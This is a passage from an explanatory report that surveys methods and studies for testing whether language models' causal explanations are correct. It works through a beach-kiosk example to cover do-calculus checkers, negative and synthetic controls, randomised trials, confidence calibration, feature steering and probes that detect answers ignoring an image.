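Each test question had two possible answers, such as "I blew into it" and "I pricked it" for "The balloon expanded. What was the cause?" GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models wrote an explanation for each answer, and IBE-Eval chose between them. It picked the right one in 70% to 77% of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-3.5 averaged 54% when judging the same explanations, and people were right at least 90% of the time.

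Consistency alone was nearly useless, at 51% to 55%, because a valid deduction guarantees a true conclusion only if the premises are true, and the logic program takes its premises from the explanation. In the explanation for the pricked balloon, for example, the balloon deflates, the pressure inside falls, and the air outside then makes the balloon expand. The last step is physically wrong, but it connects the prick to the expansion, so the explanation received the highest score for consistency.

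The other features worked better because models tend to write differently when they defend an unlikely answer. On average, explanations of wrong answers had 6% more steps and 10% more new concepts, and they contained more hedging. Hedging was the best predictor of the four, but its score adds up the uncertainty of every assumption, so it also partly measures length.

The case for the kiosk has none of these weaknesses. It is short, each step is believable, and it contains no hedging. IBE-Eval also only compares explanations, so someone would first have to think of the weather as a rival. Even then, the two explanations would probably score about the same. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that a false explanation can be logically consistent.

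Cui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Nuance Matters*, tested a different kind of consistency by asking 21 models to write factors that would strengthen or weaken a causal claim, and then to rank those factors. For the kiosk, a strong current in the bay would strengthen the claim, and a rope that keeps swimmers near the shore would weaken it. GPT-4o ranked a strengthening factor above a weakening one in 96% of pairs. But when it ranked the weakening factors among themselves, its ranking matched the order of strength in which it had written them for only about 61% of pairs. A model that fails this test has no stable idea of how the supposed cause works, but a model that passes may still have a false one.

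### Time order, sufficiency and necessity

Another approach is to break the causal claim into parts. *Zero-Shot Event Causality Identification via Multi-source Evidence Fuzzy Aggregation* (Zeng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines one event as causing another if it starts no later than the other, it ensures that the other happens (sufficiency), and the other would not have happened without it (necessity).

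The kiosk's opening meets the time-order condition if it came before the swimmer got into trouble. It isn't sufficient for a rescue, because 58 of the 100 open days had none, and it isn't necessary, because 18 of the closed days had one. But hot weather also fails both conditions, since half of the hot days had no rescue and 10 of the cool days had one. Applied strictly, the definition rejects most everyday causes, because they only make their effects more likely.

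Zeng and colleagues therefore ask a model for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. They ask separate questions about time order, sufficiency and necessity, and combine the answers in a formula that gives a higher score when the answers support one another. They also ask how strongly one event depends on the other, whether the two are really the same event, and whether the text contains words like "because". The table shows how well GPT-4o-mini's answers matched human annotators' labels for pairs of events within sentences from news articles.

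| Method | Asserted links that were correct | Labelled links found |
|---|---|---|
| One direct question | 15.4% | 77.8% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 16.2% | 86.9% |
| Separate questions, which must all agree | 22.1% | 37.5% |
| Separate questions, combined by formula | 38.7% | 65.7% |

With the method, about 61% of the links that GPT-4o-mini asserted were still wrong, down from 85%. It also missed about a third of the labelled links. Across six models and three datasets, Zeng and colleagues report an average gain in precision (the share of asserted links that are correct) of 9.3% over the next-best method that needs no training.

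It is less clear that the three-part definition explains the improvement. On another set of news stories, removing any one of the three main questions lowered precision from 39.5% to between 35.2% and 37.5%. Removing the vaguer question about how strongly one event depends on the other lowered it the most, to 33.3%.

The labels are also an imperfect standard, because annotators read the articles but didn't investigate the events. One article reports that the remains of a warehouse were smouldering on Tuesday morning, and mentions a fire reported at 3:33 a.m. The annotators labelled the smouldering as the cause of the fire. The new method produced the same answer and was scored as correct, while two other methods that identified the fire as the cause were scored as having the direction wrong.

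Of the three conditions, only time order can be read directly from a record such as a log or a timestamp. Asking whether the rescue would have happened with the kiosk shut restates the original causal question. A model that relies on the tempted-swimmer explanation will answer that question wrongly, and the error will carry through the formula to its result.

### Checking the reasoning against a graph

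If someone has drawn a causal graph, a computer can check whether a conclusion follows from it. The method uses Pearl's do-calculus, three rules for rewriting probabilities that contain an intervention. Each rule applies only if the outcome becomes independent of some variable once certain arrows have been erased from the graph:

1. An observation can be dropped if it adds no information about the outcome.
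2. An intervention can be replaced by an observation if the two give the same probabilities.
3. An intervention can be dropped if it has no effect on the outcome.

In the true graph of the beach, arrows run from the weather W to the kiosk K and to rescues R. The probability of a rescue on a day with known weather, if the council forces the kiosk open, simplifies in two steps:

P(R | do(K), W) = P(R | K, W) by rule 2

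P(R | K, W) = P(R | W) by rule 1

Both steps are allowed because the only connection between K and R runs through W, and fixing W blocks it. On a hot day, the chance of a rescue is therefore 50% whatever the council does. If we don't know the weather, rule 2 no longer applies, so we can't validly derive P(R | do(K)) = P(R | K). A checker would therefore reject 42% as the chance of a rescue when the council forces the kiosk open. Rule 3 gives the correct answer, P(R | do(K)) = P(R), which is 30%.

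*Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) automates such checks with a program called DoVerifier. The program starts from a model's expression, applies every permitted rule to it and then to each result, and stops when it reaches the target expression or runs out of options. It made no mistakes on more than 10,000 artificial pairs of equivalent expressions. The researchers used it to grade four small models on CLadder, the benchmark whose questions supply the causal structure and the probabilities. In the last column, each model had a second try after automatic feedback on its first expression.

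| Model | Exact match with the answer key | GPT-4o as judge | DoVerifier | DoVerifier, after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 60% | 73% | 93% |
| Mistral 7B | 58% | 80% | 94% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 88% | 66% | 90% | 98% |
| Gemma 7B | 80% | 58% | 84% | 87% |

DoVerifier accepts every exact match and adds equivalent expressions, so its scores had to be at least as high as those from exact matching. The difference shows how many valid answers exact matching missed. The third row gives a reason not to use a language model as the judge. GPT-4o accepted 66% of the answers when 88% matched the key exactly, so it must have rejected exact matches making up at least 22% of all answers.

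The gains from feedback are harder to interpret because asking again may have helped by itself. The feedback also does not take the original question into account, so a corrected expression can be valid but answer a different question. He et al. add that some leading models already score close to 100% on CLadder, whose graphs have only a few variables.

DoVerifier checks the reasoning against the graph but not the graph itself, which may come from the same model as the answer. Suppose the model draws the other graph that fits the beach data, in which the kiosk affects the weather and the weather affects rescues. Nothing in that graph affects the kiosk, so rule 2 does apply and P(R | do(K)) = P(R | K) is a valid derivation. DoVerifier would then certify that forcing the kiosk open leads to rescues on 42% of days. Although every step would be correct, the council would close the kiosk without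 reducing the number of rescues.

### Adjusting for the weather

The simplest test that uses data is to compare rescues on days when the kiosk is open and days when it is closed, separately for hot and cool days. The gap in rescues then disappears, but this test is possible only if someone suspected the weather and recorded it. If the kiosk also opens more often on public holidays, when the beach is crowded, a gap will remain until someone adjusts for holidays too.

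Adjusting for the wrong variable can introduce an error. Suppose the local newspaper mentions the beach only on days when the kiosk is open or there is a rescue, and a researcher studies only those days. The sample includes all 100 open days, 42 of them with a rescue. It includes only 18 closed days, all with a rescue, because the paper doesn't mention the beach on closed days without one. Opening the kiosk would then seem to cut the risk of a rescue from 100% to 42%, and more data from the same newspaper wouldn't correct the error.

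### Outcomes the cause could not affect

A negative control is an outcome that the supposed cause can't affect but the suspected confounders can. It can reveal confounding that adjustment has missed. If the kiosk opens at noon, rescues before noon can serve as a negative control. If those rescues are also more common on days when the kiosk opens, afternoon ice cream sales can't be the reason, so those days must differ in some other way.

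In observational studies of flu vaccines, healthy people may be more likely to get vaccinated, which makes the vaccine look more effective than it is. Doctors may also urge their frailest patients to get it, which makes it look less effective. Remschmidt, Wichmann and Harder (2015), in *Frequency and impact of confounding by indication and healthy vaccinee bias*, reviewed 23 observational studies and rated 19 of them at high risk of one or both biases. They compared the vaccine's apparent benefit during and outside the flu season to detect bias that remained after adjustment. The vaccine can't prevent flu when there is little flu to catch, so a benefit outside the season suggests that the vaccinated people were healthier to begin with. Baum, Kulathinal and Auranen (2021), in *Spotlight influenza*, also checked their estimates with negative control outcomes, which the vaccine shouldn't affect.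 Their study covered people aged 65 to 100 in Finland over eight flu seasons.

Researchers can also test a dummy cause, one that should have no effect. *Long-term neurologic outcomes of COVID-19* compared the neurologic outcomes of more than a million people by whether they had received a flu vaccine on an odd or an even date. A difference would have pointed to a fault in the data or the analysis. But people vaccinated on odd dates are presumably as healthy as those vaccinated on even dates, so this test can't detect confounding by health. The study therefore also tested three outcomes with no expected link to COVID-19 and found no significant association. It also confirmed the known link between COVID-19 and fatigue, which matters because an analysis too weak to find anything would pass every test in which no link is expected.

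The reliability of this test depends on the choice of control. Using morning rescues would miss a confounder that operates only in the afternoon, such as a tide or a school timetable. It could also wrongly suggest confounding if families arrive early because they know the kiosk will open.

### A comparison built from similar cases

When there is only one case to study, it can be compared with a mixture of other cases, which economists call a synthetic control. Suppose a kiosk opened at a beach last year, and rescues there rose from 20 in the summer before to 26 in the summer after. No neighbouring beach is quite like it, but a mixture of two may be. One had 12 rescues and then 17, and the other had 28 and then 35. Their average also rose from 20 to 26, so rescues rose just as much without a kiosk. A well-known study compared the Basque Country with a synthetic control built from other regions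 and found that its output per person fell about 10 percentage points behind the control's after terrorism began in the late 1960s.

The mixture should match the real case over a long period, because many combinations will match a single summer by chance. The mixture can't account for a shock that hits only the real case, such as a new sandbank in the year the kiosk opened.

*Event Causality Identification with Synthetic Control* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to five-sentence stories. In one, Denise plays *Pokémon Go* while walking, nearly gets hit by a car, and decides to play only on the sidewalk. To test whether an earlier event caused the ending, the method searches a collection of children's stories for ones that begin similarly but lack that event. It converts these stories into lists of numbers, finds the weighted combination of their beginnings that best matches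 the original beginning, and applies the same weights to their endings. It then converts the result back into text and uses GPT-3.5 to check whether the original ending occurs in it. If it does, the event was apparently not needed. With fewer than two suitable stories, the method returns "indeterminate", an option that most of the systems in this report lack.

On 70 difficult stories, 26.6% of the causes the method named were correct, compared with 20.5% for GPT-4 Turbo. The method found 75% of the true causes, compared with 85% for GPT-4 Turbo. Asking GPT-4 Turbo directly whether the ending would still have happened without each event lowered its precision from 20.5% to 15.7%.

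The comparison favours the new method, because Wang and colleagues chose the 70 stories for having at least three false positives from GPT-4 Turbo. Only four events precede each ending, so at most one can be a true cause. A program that always named all four events as causes would be right up to 25% of the time, almost as often as the new method. GPT-3.5 also matched endings loosely. It accepted a reconstructed ending in which parents drink coffee with a little mouse as a match for "I felt much better", because a child in that ending feels better.

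Even a better version of the method would compare a story with other stories, which show what writers think usually happens next. If many of those stories associate ice cream with accidents at sea, the method will repeat that association. A synthetic beach built from real rescue records would not have this problem.

### Tossing a coin

A randomised trial removes the need to guess the confounders. Every morning, the council tosses a coin to decide whether the kiosk opens. The coin doesn't depend on the weather, the holidays or anything else, so in the long run the two groups of days differ only in whether the kiosk is open. The rate of rescues will be close to 30% in both groups.

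How close depends on the number of days. With 100 days in each group, the 95% margin of error for the difference is:

1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 0.127

The margin of error is about 13 percentage points, small enough to rule out an effect of 24 points but not one of 10. Narrowing it to 3 points would take nearly 3,600 days, or about ten years. A trial also measures only an average effect, so it can't show what caused last Saturday's rescue, and its result may not apply to a beach with stronger currents.

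Trials don't automatically separate direct causes from indirect ones, either. If the council could control the temperature, a trial would show that heat increases rescues, but testing for a direct effect would also require holding the number of swimmers fixed. *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 models could run such experiments themselves. The models had to find the direct causes of an outcome, with a limited budget for observing and changing variables that had meaningless names.

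The models rarely held the other variables fixed. In the simpler version of the task, where all effects were linear, they did so only on the largest budget, and in just 15% of attempts. A budget 125 times larger raised their success rate from 17% to 78%, mostly because they tried more variables. When the researchers gave one mid-range model data from properly controlled experiments, it found the right structure in 14 of 15 systems, compared with 9 when it had the same amount of data on total effects.

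Liu and colleagues attribute 94.4% of the classified errors in the linear version to the design of experiments rather than to the conclusions drawn from them. That division is debatable because in 80% of the linear cases with stored observations, the models already had enough data to identify the direct causes but never did the necessary calculation, which could also count as a failure of analysis.

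Even a well-designed trial can give a false result if the analyst keeps trying different calculations. They might adjust for the tide, then for weekends, and then leave out the stormy days, until the kiosk seems to have an effect. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026) gave eleven models data from experiments with no true effect. A conventional analysis would wrongly find an effect 5% of the time. When the models could search through adjustments on the complete data, they wrongly found one in 9.6% to 12.5% of experiments. When they had to commit to each analysis before seeing the data it would apply to, the rate was 5.4% to 7.9%.

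A single badly chosen method can also produce a false result. *Fisher-R1* (2026) describes a case where GPT-5.4 detected outliers in a dataset, still used ordinary linear regression, and reported a false discovery. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (2025) describes agents that look for ways to refute a hypothesis, in a procedure that aims to keep the rate of false discoveries below a limit set in advance.

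### When a model and the data disagree

Most organisations have a table of past records but can't run a trial. An algorithm can search the table for causal links, but it lacks the background knowledge to rule out impossible ones, such as kiosks heating the air. *Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution* (Batool, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) combines such an algorithm with a language model, which has that knowledge but not the data in the table.

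GPT-4o first writes rules for the subject, for example that clinical measurements can't affect a person's age. It then judges every possible link ten times and checks the majority verdict against the rules. Separately, a standard algorithm called GES proposes links from the data. The method keeps every link on which the two agree and scores the rest:

score = 0.40 × improvement in fit + 0.25 × nonlinear dependence explained + 0.35 × the model's support

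The model's support counts for less when its ten explanations differ in meaning. A disputed link stays in the graph if it has a positive score and doesn't create a loop. The table compares the resulting graphs with the accepted ones using F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1.

| Subject of the dataset | GES alone | GPT-4o with descriptions of the variables | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coma | 0.571 | 0.667 | 0.978 |
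| Alzheimer's disease | 0.335 | 0.673 | 0.881 |
| Milk filtration | 0.588 | 0.718 | 0.871 |
| Cerebral palsy | 0.502 | 0.539 | 0.805 |
| Walking | 0.786 | 0.257 | 0.683 |

Combining GPT-4o with the data did better than using either alone on four of the five datasets, which suggests that their errors differ. On the fifth, the walking data, GPT-4o did very badly, and adding it made the result worse than using the data alone. GPT-4o could name hardly any of the variables in these datasets from memory, so it probably wasn't reciting the published graphs, though Batool and colleagues can't rule that out.

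The scoring rule may be flawed. The researchers standardise each part of the score across all disputed links before adding the parts together. If this includes subtracting the average, as it usually does, a positive score only means that a link scored better than the average disputed link. Some links would then nearly always score above zero, even if all of them were false.

In the kiosk example, the greater danger is that the algorithm and the model agree on a false cause. Suppose the table lists kiosk openings and rescues but not the weather. The algorithm will find that openings and rescues are linked, and the model may rate it as plausible that ice cream tempts people across the bay. If both draw the arrow from kiosk to rescues, the method keeps the arrow without scoring it. Batool and colleagues leave hidden confounders, such as the weather in this example, to future work.

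### What each test needs and misses

| Test | What it needs | Errors it can catch | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency, parsimony, coherence and hedging | The text and a rival explanation | Broken or laboured arguments | Well-written falsehoods |
| Time order | Reliable times for both events | Causes that came too late | Earlier events that had no effect |
| Sufficiency and necessity | A judgement of what would happen with and without the cause | Events that merely came first | Mistakes in that judgement |
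| Do-calculus | A causal graph | Conclusions that don't follow from the graph | A wrong graph |
| Adjustment | Records of the confounders | Confounding by recorded variables | Unrecorded confounders, and bias from adjusting for the wrong variable |
| Negative control | An outcome that shares the confounders but is beyond the cause's reach | Confounding that remains after adjustment | Confounders that don't affect the control |
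| Synthetic control | Similar cases without the cause, with long records | Changes that would have happened anyway | Shocks that hit only the case in question |
| Randomised trial | Control over the cause, many cases and an analysis fixed beforehand | Confounding of any kind | Small effects, the route of the effect, and the causes of single events |
| Reconciling a model with data | A data table with meaningful variable names | Links with weak support from one source | Errors that both sources share |

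## Confidence, agreement and internal signals as warnings

Most of the tests described so far need records, similar cases or an experiment. Someone who has just read a model's explanation often has none of these, but can check the level of confidence given in the answer or ask the question again in different words. Researchers with access to a model's internal calculations can also look for warning signs in them.

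Confidence can be useful in two ways. The first is calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of claims that turn out right. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 causal claims a confidence of 80%, about 80 of them should be true. The second is helping a reader sort true claims from false ones, which requires the model to be more confident in the true ones. A model can be perfectly calibrated without doing this. For example, if a quarter of its claims are true and it gives every claim a confidence of 25%, the reader can't use its confidence to tell which claims to believe.

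### Direct links in six published graphs

*From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (August 2026) examines both properties for causal claims. The researchers took six published causal graphs and asked 12 open-weight models, with 4 to 72 billion parameters, whether the first variable in each ordered pair causes the second. They used five prompt styles. The plainest gave only the subject and the variable names, and the others added definitions, asked for step-by-step reasoning, showed five solved examples, or combined examples with reasoning. The models answered about 2.5 million questions in total.

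The table gives averages for the five larger models. Precision is the share of claimed links that are in the published graph, and recall is the share of the graph's links that the models found.

| Subject of the graph | Variables | Direct links | Precision | Precision expected from guessing | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung disease | 7 | 8 | 0.608 | 0.190 | 0.830 |
| River ecology | 15 | 25 | 0.216 | 0.119 | 0.597 |
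| COVID-19 vaccination | 20 | 26 | 0.412 | 0.068 | 0.545 |
| Coal gasifier failures | 39 | 39 | 0.069 | 0.026 | 0.505 |
| Liver disease | 70 | 123 | 0.086 | 0.025 | 0.593 |
| Electrical tests of muscles | 186 | 273 | 0.018 | 0.008 | 0.480 |

On the largest graph, average precision was also 0.018 for the smaller models, meaning that about two of every 100 predicted links were in the published graph. The models found nearly half of the graph's 273 links only because they predicted so many. At these averages, a model would need to predict roughly 7,300 links to find 131 of them.

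The best results, on the lung disease graph, may partly reflect memorization. Given only a description of the graph and its source, five models could name most of its variables, and Llama 3.3 70B reproduced nearly all of its links. No model passed this test on the other five graphs.

The models accepted 40.0% of indirect links and 36.0% of reversed links as direct causes, compared with 28.2% of the remaining unlinked pairs. Because the remaining pairs are far more numerous, they make up about 89% of the 712,000 false links. The models were therefore especially prone to mistaking indirect causes for direct ones, but this explains only a small part of the excess.

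Some of the "yes" answers for indirect links may also be fair, given how the question was worded. The study counts "yes" as a claim of direct causation, but the question in all five prompts is "Does A cause B?" In four of them, the word "directly" appears only in the request for a confidence score or in the solved examples, and the fifth omits it. Heat does cause beach rescues, so "yes" is correct even if the effect runs through the number of swimmers. The wording doesn't explain the reversed links, however. In a follow-up experiment, four of the models were given three options: a direct link in one direction, a direct link in the other, or no direct link. On the largest graph, they still answered that there was a link for 13.2% to 91.0% of the unlinked pairs, depending on the model.

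Stated confidence gave little warning of these errors. It was at least 80% for 80.8% of the false indirect links and 84.6% of the reversed ones. With only names in the prompt, the models reported a direct link at that level of confidence for 13.6% of the indirect pairs, compared with 55.2% when the prompt used examples plus reasoning. The examples may partly explain the increase, because three of the five show a real link and all five come with a confidence between 88% and 98%. A model that imitates them will answer "yes" too often, and with high confidence, on a graph where fewer than one pair in 100 has a link.

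Some of the "false" links may be real, since the designers of the published graphs had to decide which variables to include and how finely to divide them, but this is unlikely to explain a precision of 0.018. The study also covers only general relations between variables, so it doesn't show how well confidence works as a warning for explanations of particular events.

### Four measures of confidence

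The study compares four ways of measuring confidence in a yes-or-no answer:

- Stated confidence is the number the model gives when asked, divided by 100.
- Probability-based confidence uses the scores, called logits, that a model computes for each possible next word. If z<sub>yes</sub> and z<sub>no</sub> are the logits for the two answers, then p(yes) = e<sup>z<sub>yes</sub></sup> / (e<sup>z<sub>yes</sub></sup> + e<sup>z<sub>no</sub></sup>). The confidence is p(yes) or p(no), whichever is larger.
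- Agreement between prompts is the share of the five prompts that lead the model to its majority answer. If four prompts produce "yes" and one produces "no", the confidence in "yes" is 0.8.
- Agreement between models is the share of models that give the majority answer to the same prompt. The researchers computed it separately for the seven smaller and the five larger models.

To measure calibration error, they sorted the answers into ten bins by confidence and averaged the squared gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence in an answer and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower values are better for both. The third measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means that confidence is no help in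 telling them apart. The larger models had these averages:

| Measure of confidence | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between prompts | 0.016 | 0.127 | 0.772 |
| Agreement between models | 0.024 | 0.139 | 0.704 |
| Stated confidence | 0.205 | 0.320 | 0.448 |
| Probability-based confidence | 0.217 | 0.346 | 0.582 |

The calibration error squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy, so 0.205 corresponds to a typical gap of about 45 percentage points, and 0.016 to about 13. Probability-based confidence did badly because it was often close to 1 whether the answer was right or wrong. Rescaling the logits can make these confidence values less extreme, but it doesn't change which answer the model ranks first, and it left the AUROC of the two models in that experiment nearly unchanged.

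Both kinds of agreement did better than stated confidence on every graph and by all three measures, for smaller and larger models alike. The advantage was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but with only six graphs it couldn't have been. The lowest p-value the test can produce, when one method wins on all six graphs, is 2/2⁶ ≈ 0.031. Correcting for six comparisons raises this to 0.1875, far above the usual limit of 0.05. The study therefore can't establish that agreement is better in general, but the lack of significance isn't evidence against it either.

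The wording of the prompts may also partly explain the poor result for stated confidence. Three of the prompts ask for the model's confidence "that A directly causes B". A model that is sure there is no link may reply "No, 5%", meaning a 5% chance of a link, but the study scores this as 5% confidence in the answer "no". This would explain how an AUROC can fall below 0.5. For Gemma 4 31B on the largest graph, the AUROC was 0.013 with the names-only prompt, so right answers nearly always came with lower numbers than wrong ones. With the step-by-step prompt, which asks only for "Confidence", it was 0.871. Other models improved less, so wording is probably not the only cause. The ambiguity doesn't affect the false links with a confidence of 80% or more, because both readings of the number agree when the answer is "yes".

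### What agreement can filter out

A high AUROC may also be less useful than it looks. On the larger graphs, nearly every "no" is right and nearly every "yes" is wrong, so any measure that gives higher confidence to "no" will score well. But in a causal explanation the model has already asserted a cause, so someone checking it needs to know which of the model's positive claims to believe.

Agreement between prompts is only weak evidence for a causal claim, although disagreement is a good reason to distrust one. In one test, keeping only links with agreement of at least 0.8 between prompts cut the number of links claimed by the larger models by 44.7% and raised average precision from 0.250 to 0.331. It also removed some true links, so the F1 score, which balances precision and recall, barely changed (0.314 before and 0.310 after). About two in three of the remaining links were still false.

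Errors survive this filter when every prompt or model produces the same mistake. Rewording a question can expose a model that relies on word order, but it does not change what the model learned in training. In He's study of policy effects, models that got a counter-intuitive result wrong tended to repeat the same wrong answer. Asking another model helps more if the two learned different things. But most models learn from similar text, and a false belief that is common in that text can lead all of them to the same error, so a council that asks five models about its ice-cream kiosk does not get five independent answers.

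### Patterns in balanced evidence

The direct-link study tested models on causal questions without giving them any data. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, an October 2026 study, gave models evidence meant to be neutral and compared their answers with people's. Earlier work had shown models rating useless pills as effective, but had not compared them with people. The new study recruited 100 people for each of three tasks and collected 100 answers per task from each of nine models, including GPT-5.2.

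In the first task, participants read 39 statements about animals from two groups and chose which group to pick a teammate from. The larger group had 18 good deeds and 8 bad ones, and the smaller had 9 and 4, so both had the same share of good deeds. The second task was a choice between two companies, one with 16 favourable and 8 unfavourable reports and the other with 8 and 4. The researchers treated an even split between the two options as unbiased.

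The third task consisted of two short stories. In one, emails between your boss and a coworker increase sharply the day before a meeting where you learn that you won't get a promotion. In the other, the owners of three rival construction firms stay at the same bed and breakfast with their families, and all three firms later raise their prices. Participants rated how connected the events were, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("a great deal"), with 4 meaning "uncertain".

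| | Value treated as neutral | People | Average of nine models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the smaller group of animals | 50% | 46% | 15% | 12% |
| Chose the smaller company | 50% | 40% | 31% | 43% |
| Rating of the connection in the stories | 4 | 4.34 | 5.37 | 6.24 |

The researchers conclude that models have a stronger tendency than people to identify patterns that aren't there. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the difference but did not remove it.

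For the first two tasks, the 50% baseline is doubtful. Suppose that, before reading anything, someone considers every possible share of good deeds equally likely (a uniform prior). After reading the statements, their best estimate of the chance that a group member's next deed is good is:

(good deeds + 1) / (all deeds + 2)

This gives 19/28 ≈ 0.679 for the larger group and 10/15 ≈ 0.667 for the smaller one. The difference is tiny, but participants must choose, and anyone who always takes the better option will pick the larger group every time. The same calculation favours the larger company, by 17/26 to 9/14. Choosing the larger group may be a rational response to having more evidence about it. Somebody who expected nearly all animals in such stories to be kind would reach the opposite conclusion, so the right answer depends on prior expectations. The prompt for the first task even includes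 a statement that there is no right or wrong answer.

Even the study's control, which seems to meet this objection, doesn't prove that the models made a mistake. The researchers removed two good deeds from the larger group, leaving 16 good and 8 bad, so that its share of good deeds was lower than the smaller group's. With a uniform prior, the smaller group now has the higher estimated share, 10/15 against 17/26, but GPT-5.2 chose it only 31% of the time and GPT-4o only 22%. With a slightly more sceptical prior, equivalent to adding ten imaginary deeds to each group, half of them good, the larger group still has the higher estimate, 21/34 ≈ 0.618 against 14/23 ≈ 0.609.

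In some of their written reasons, the models cite the number of good deeds and ignore the share, which suggests a mistake. But these self-explanations may not reflect what determined the choice. When two groups had the same number of statements but different shares of good ones, the models usually chose the group with the higher share, so they can evidently use proportions when differing totals don't interfere.

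The stories are closer to causal explanation and provide better evidence. A rating above 4 is not necessarily an error, because competitors who had agreed to fix prices would be expected to raise them after meeting. But the researchers also wrote versions with clearer evidence for comparison. GPT-5.2 gave the original stories, which offered only suggestive timing, an average rating of 6.24. Its average fell to 2.55 when the promotion decision came before the emails and the price decisions came before the visits. It rose to 6.98 when records showed that the coworker had influenced the decision and that the owners had agreed to raise prices. The model therefore rated suggestive timing almost as highly as a documented connection. Qwen2.5 14B gave the original stories a lower rating, 4.58 on a range from 2.67 to 6.70. In an expanded set of ten stories, GPT-5.2 still averaged 6.17.

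The researchers excluded replies that didn't commit to a choice or a number. This removed some of the most cautious answers, such as refusals to choose because the groups looked equally good. The effect on the averages is probably small, because they dropped at most 10 of 100 replies for any model and task. The prompts may have suppressed more caution than the exclusions did, since two of the tasks include the instruction "You must provide your answers". A model that would normally explain why the evidence is too weak had little opportunity to do so.

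### Finding features inside the model

The same study used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to look for signs of these judgements inside three smaller models. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and at each layer it represents every word or part of a word as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A single number rarely has a recognisable meaning, because the model represents each idea with many numbers that it also uses for other ideas.

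A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to untangle them. Its encoder converts the list h into another list z, whose entries researchers call features. Its decoder then tries to rebuild the original list from z. Training adjusts the network to make this quantity as small as possible:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here ĥ is the rebuilt list. The first term grows with the error in rebuilding h. The second term is the sum of the feature strengths multiplied by a constant, λ, and it pushes most features to zero. Each word then activates only a few features, and researchers can guess what a feature stands for from the words that activate it most. In this study, GPT-4o suggested categories such as "negative behaviours", and two people assigned them, agreeing on 84.2% of the features.

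To find the features involved in unsupported inferences, the researchers compared each task with and without a reminder. In the animal and company tasks, the reminder was to compare proportions and ignore totals. In the story task, it was to consider alternative explanations, weigh the evidence and acknowledge uncertainty. With the reminder, features for negative behaviour became 9.0% to 16.7% more active in the animal task. In the story task, features related to analysis increased and those related to plot details decreased. The researchers suggest that models infer false connections when vivid details outweigh analysis.

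The result on the stories could have a simpler explanation. The researchers added up feature activity over the whole text, including the reminder, which is full of words about analysis. Features that respond to such words will become more active even if the model reasons no differently. As a control, the researchers used an unrelated reminder of similar length. It didn't have the same effect, so extra text alone doesn't explain the result, but it also lacked the analytical vocabulary.

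### Steering a model away from the inference

Changing the features directly is a stronger test than watching them. Each feature k has a direction w<sub>k</sub>, the list of numbers that the decoder adds when the feature is active. Let Δs<sub>k</sub> be the average change in the feature's activity produced by the reminder. While the model wrote its answer, without the reminder, the researchers replaced its activations h with:

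h′ = h + α Σ Δs<sub>k</sub> w<sub>k</sub>

The sum covers the ten features that had changed most, and α (here 0.001) sets the strength of the push. Researchers call this steering. The table compares steering with putting the reminder in the prompt.

| Model | Chose smaller group, originally | With reminder | With steering | Rating of stories, originally | With reminder | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
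| Llama 8B | 17% | 25% | 35% | 5.94 | 4.90 | 4.48 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B version) | 28% | 50% | 57% | 4.14 | 3.44 | 3.80 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11% | 24% | 32% | 5.12 | 3.80 | 4.04 |

Steering reduced the ratings of the stories by 8.2% to 24.6% and lowered answer quality by about 5%. The written reminder, which anyone can type, reduced the ratings further on two of the three models.

It is also unclear how much of the effect depends on the chosen features. Steering Llama with ten random features raised the share choosing the smaller group from 17% to 29%, two-thirds of the increase that the selected features produced. It also lowered the rating of the stories to 5.31, a little over 40% of the reduction from the selected features. Steering in a wholly random direction had almost no effect. Reversing the selected direction should have strengthened the illusion, but it made many answers unusable and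 hardly changed the rest.

Steering would also have to leave well-supported conclusions unchanged to work as a remedy. A model that gives every story a low rating will look less credulous on the ambiguous ones, but it will also miss the coworker's documented influence. The features are also limited as a warning sign, because the analysis shows how their average activity differs between two prompts, not which individual answers are wrong.

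### Detecting an answer that ignores the picture

*Mirage Probes* (June 2026) tries to classify individual answers. It examines mirages, which are descriptions that vision-language models give of images they never received, and whether something similar happens when the image is present. For example, a model might receive an X-ray and still answer from the question alone. The model's activations might reveal this even though its answer wouldn't.

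To get examples of answers that ignored the image, the researchers first asked each question with and without it. They labelled the answer given with the image as mirage-like if both answers were the same and used similar words (a cosine similarity above 0.7). They labelled it as not mirage-like if, without the image, the model said it couldn't answer. They left out cases where the model gave two different confident answers, because the image might have caused the change or merely prompted another guess.

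They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations. The basic kind computes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it into a probability:

p(mirage-like) = σ(w · h + b)

Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. To stop the probes from relying on the topic of a question, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini reword each question four times. They kept cases where the same image and nearly the same question produced a mirage-like answer in one wording and not in another. As a further check, they trained a classifier on the text of the answers alone. Probes trained on these matched cases had the following accuracy on test sets where guessing would give 50%:

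| Classifier | Ovis2.5-2B, radiology | Ovis2.5-2B, all questions | Qwen3-VL 32B, radiology | Qwen3-VL 32B, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the answer only | 61.9% | 64.9% | 59.1% | 52.2% |
| Probe, image present | 75.0% | 72.2% | 72.0% | 61.2% |
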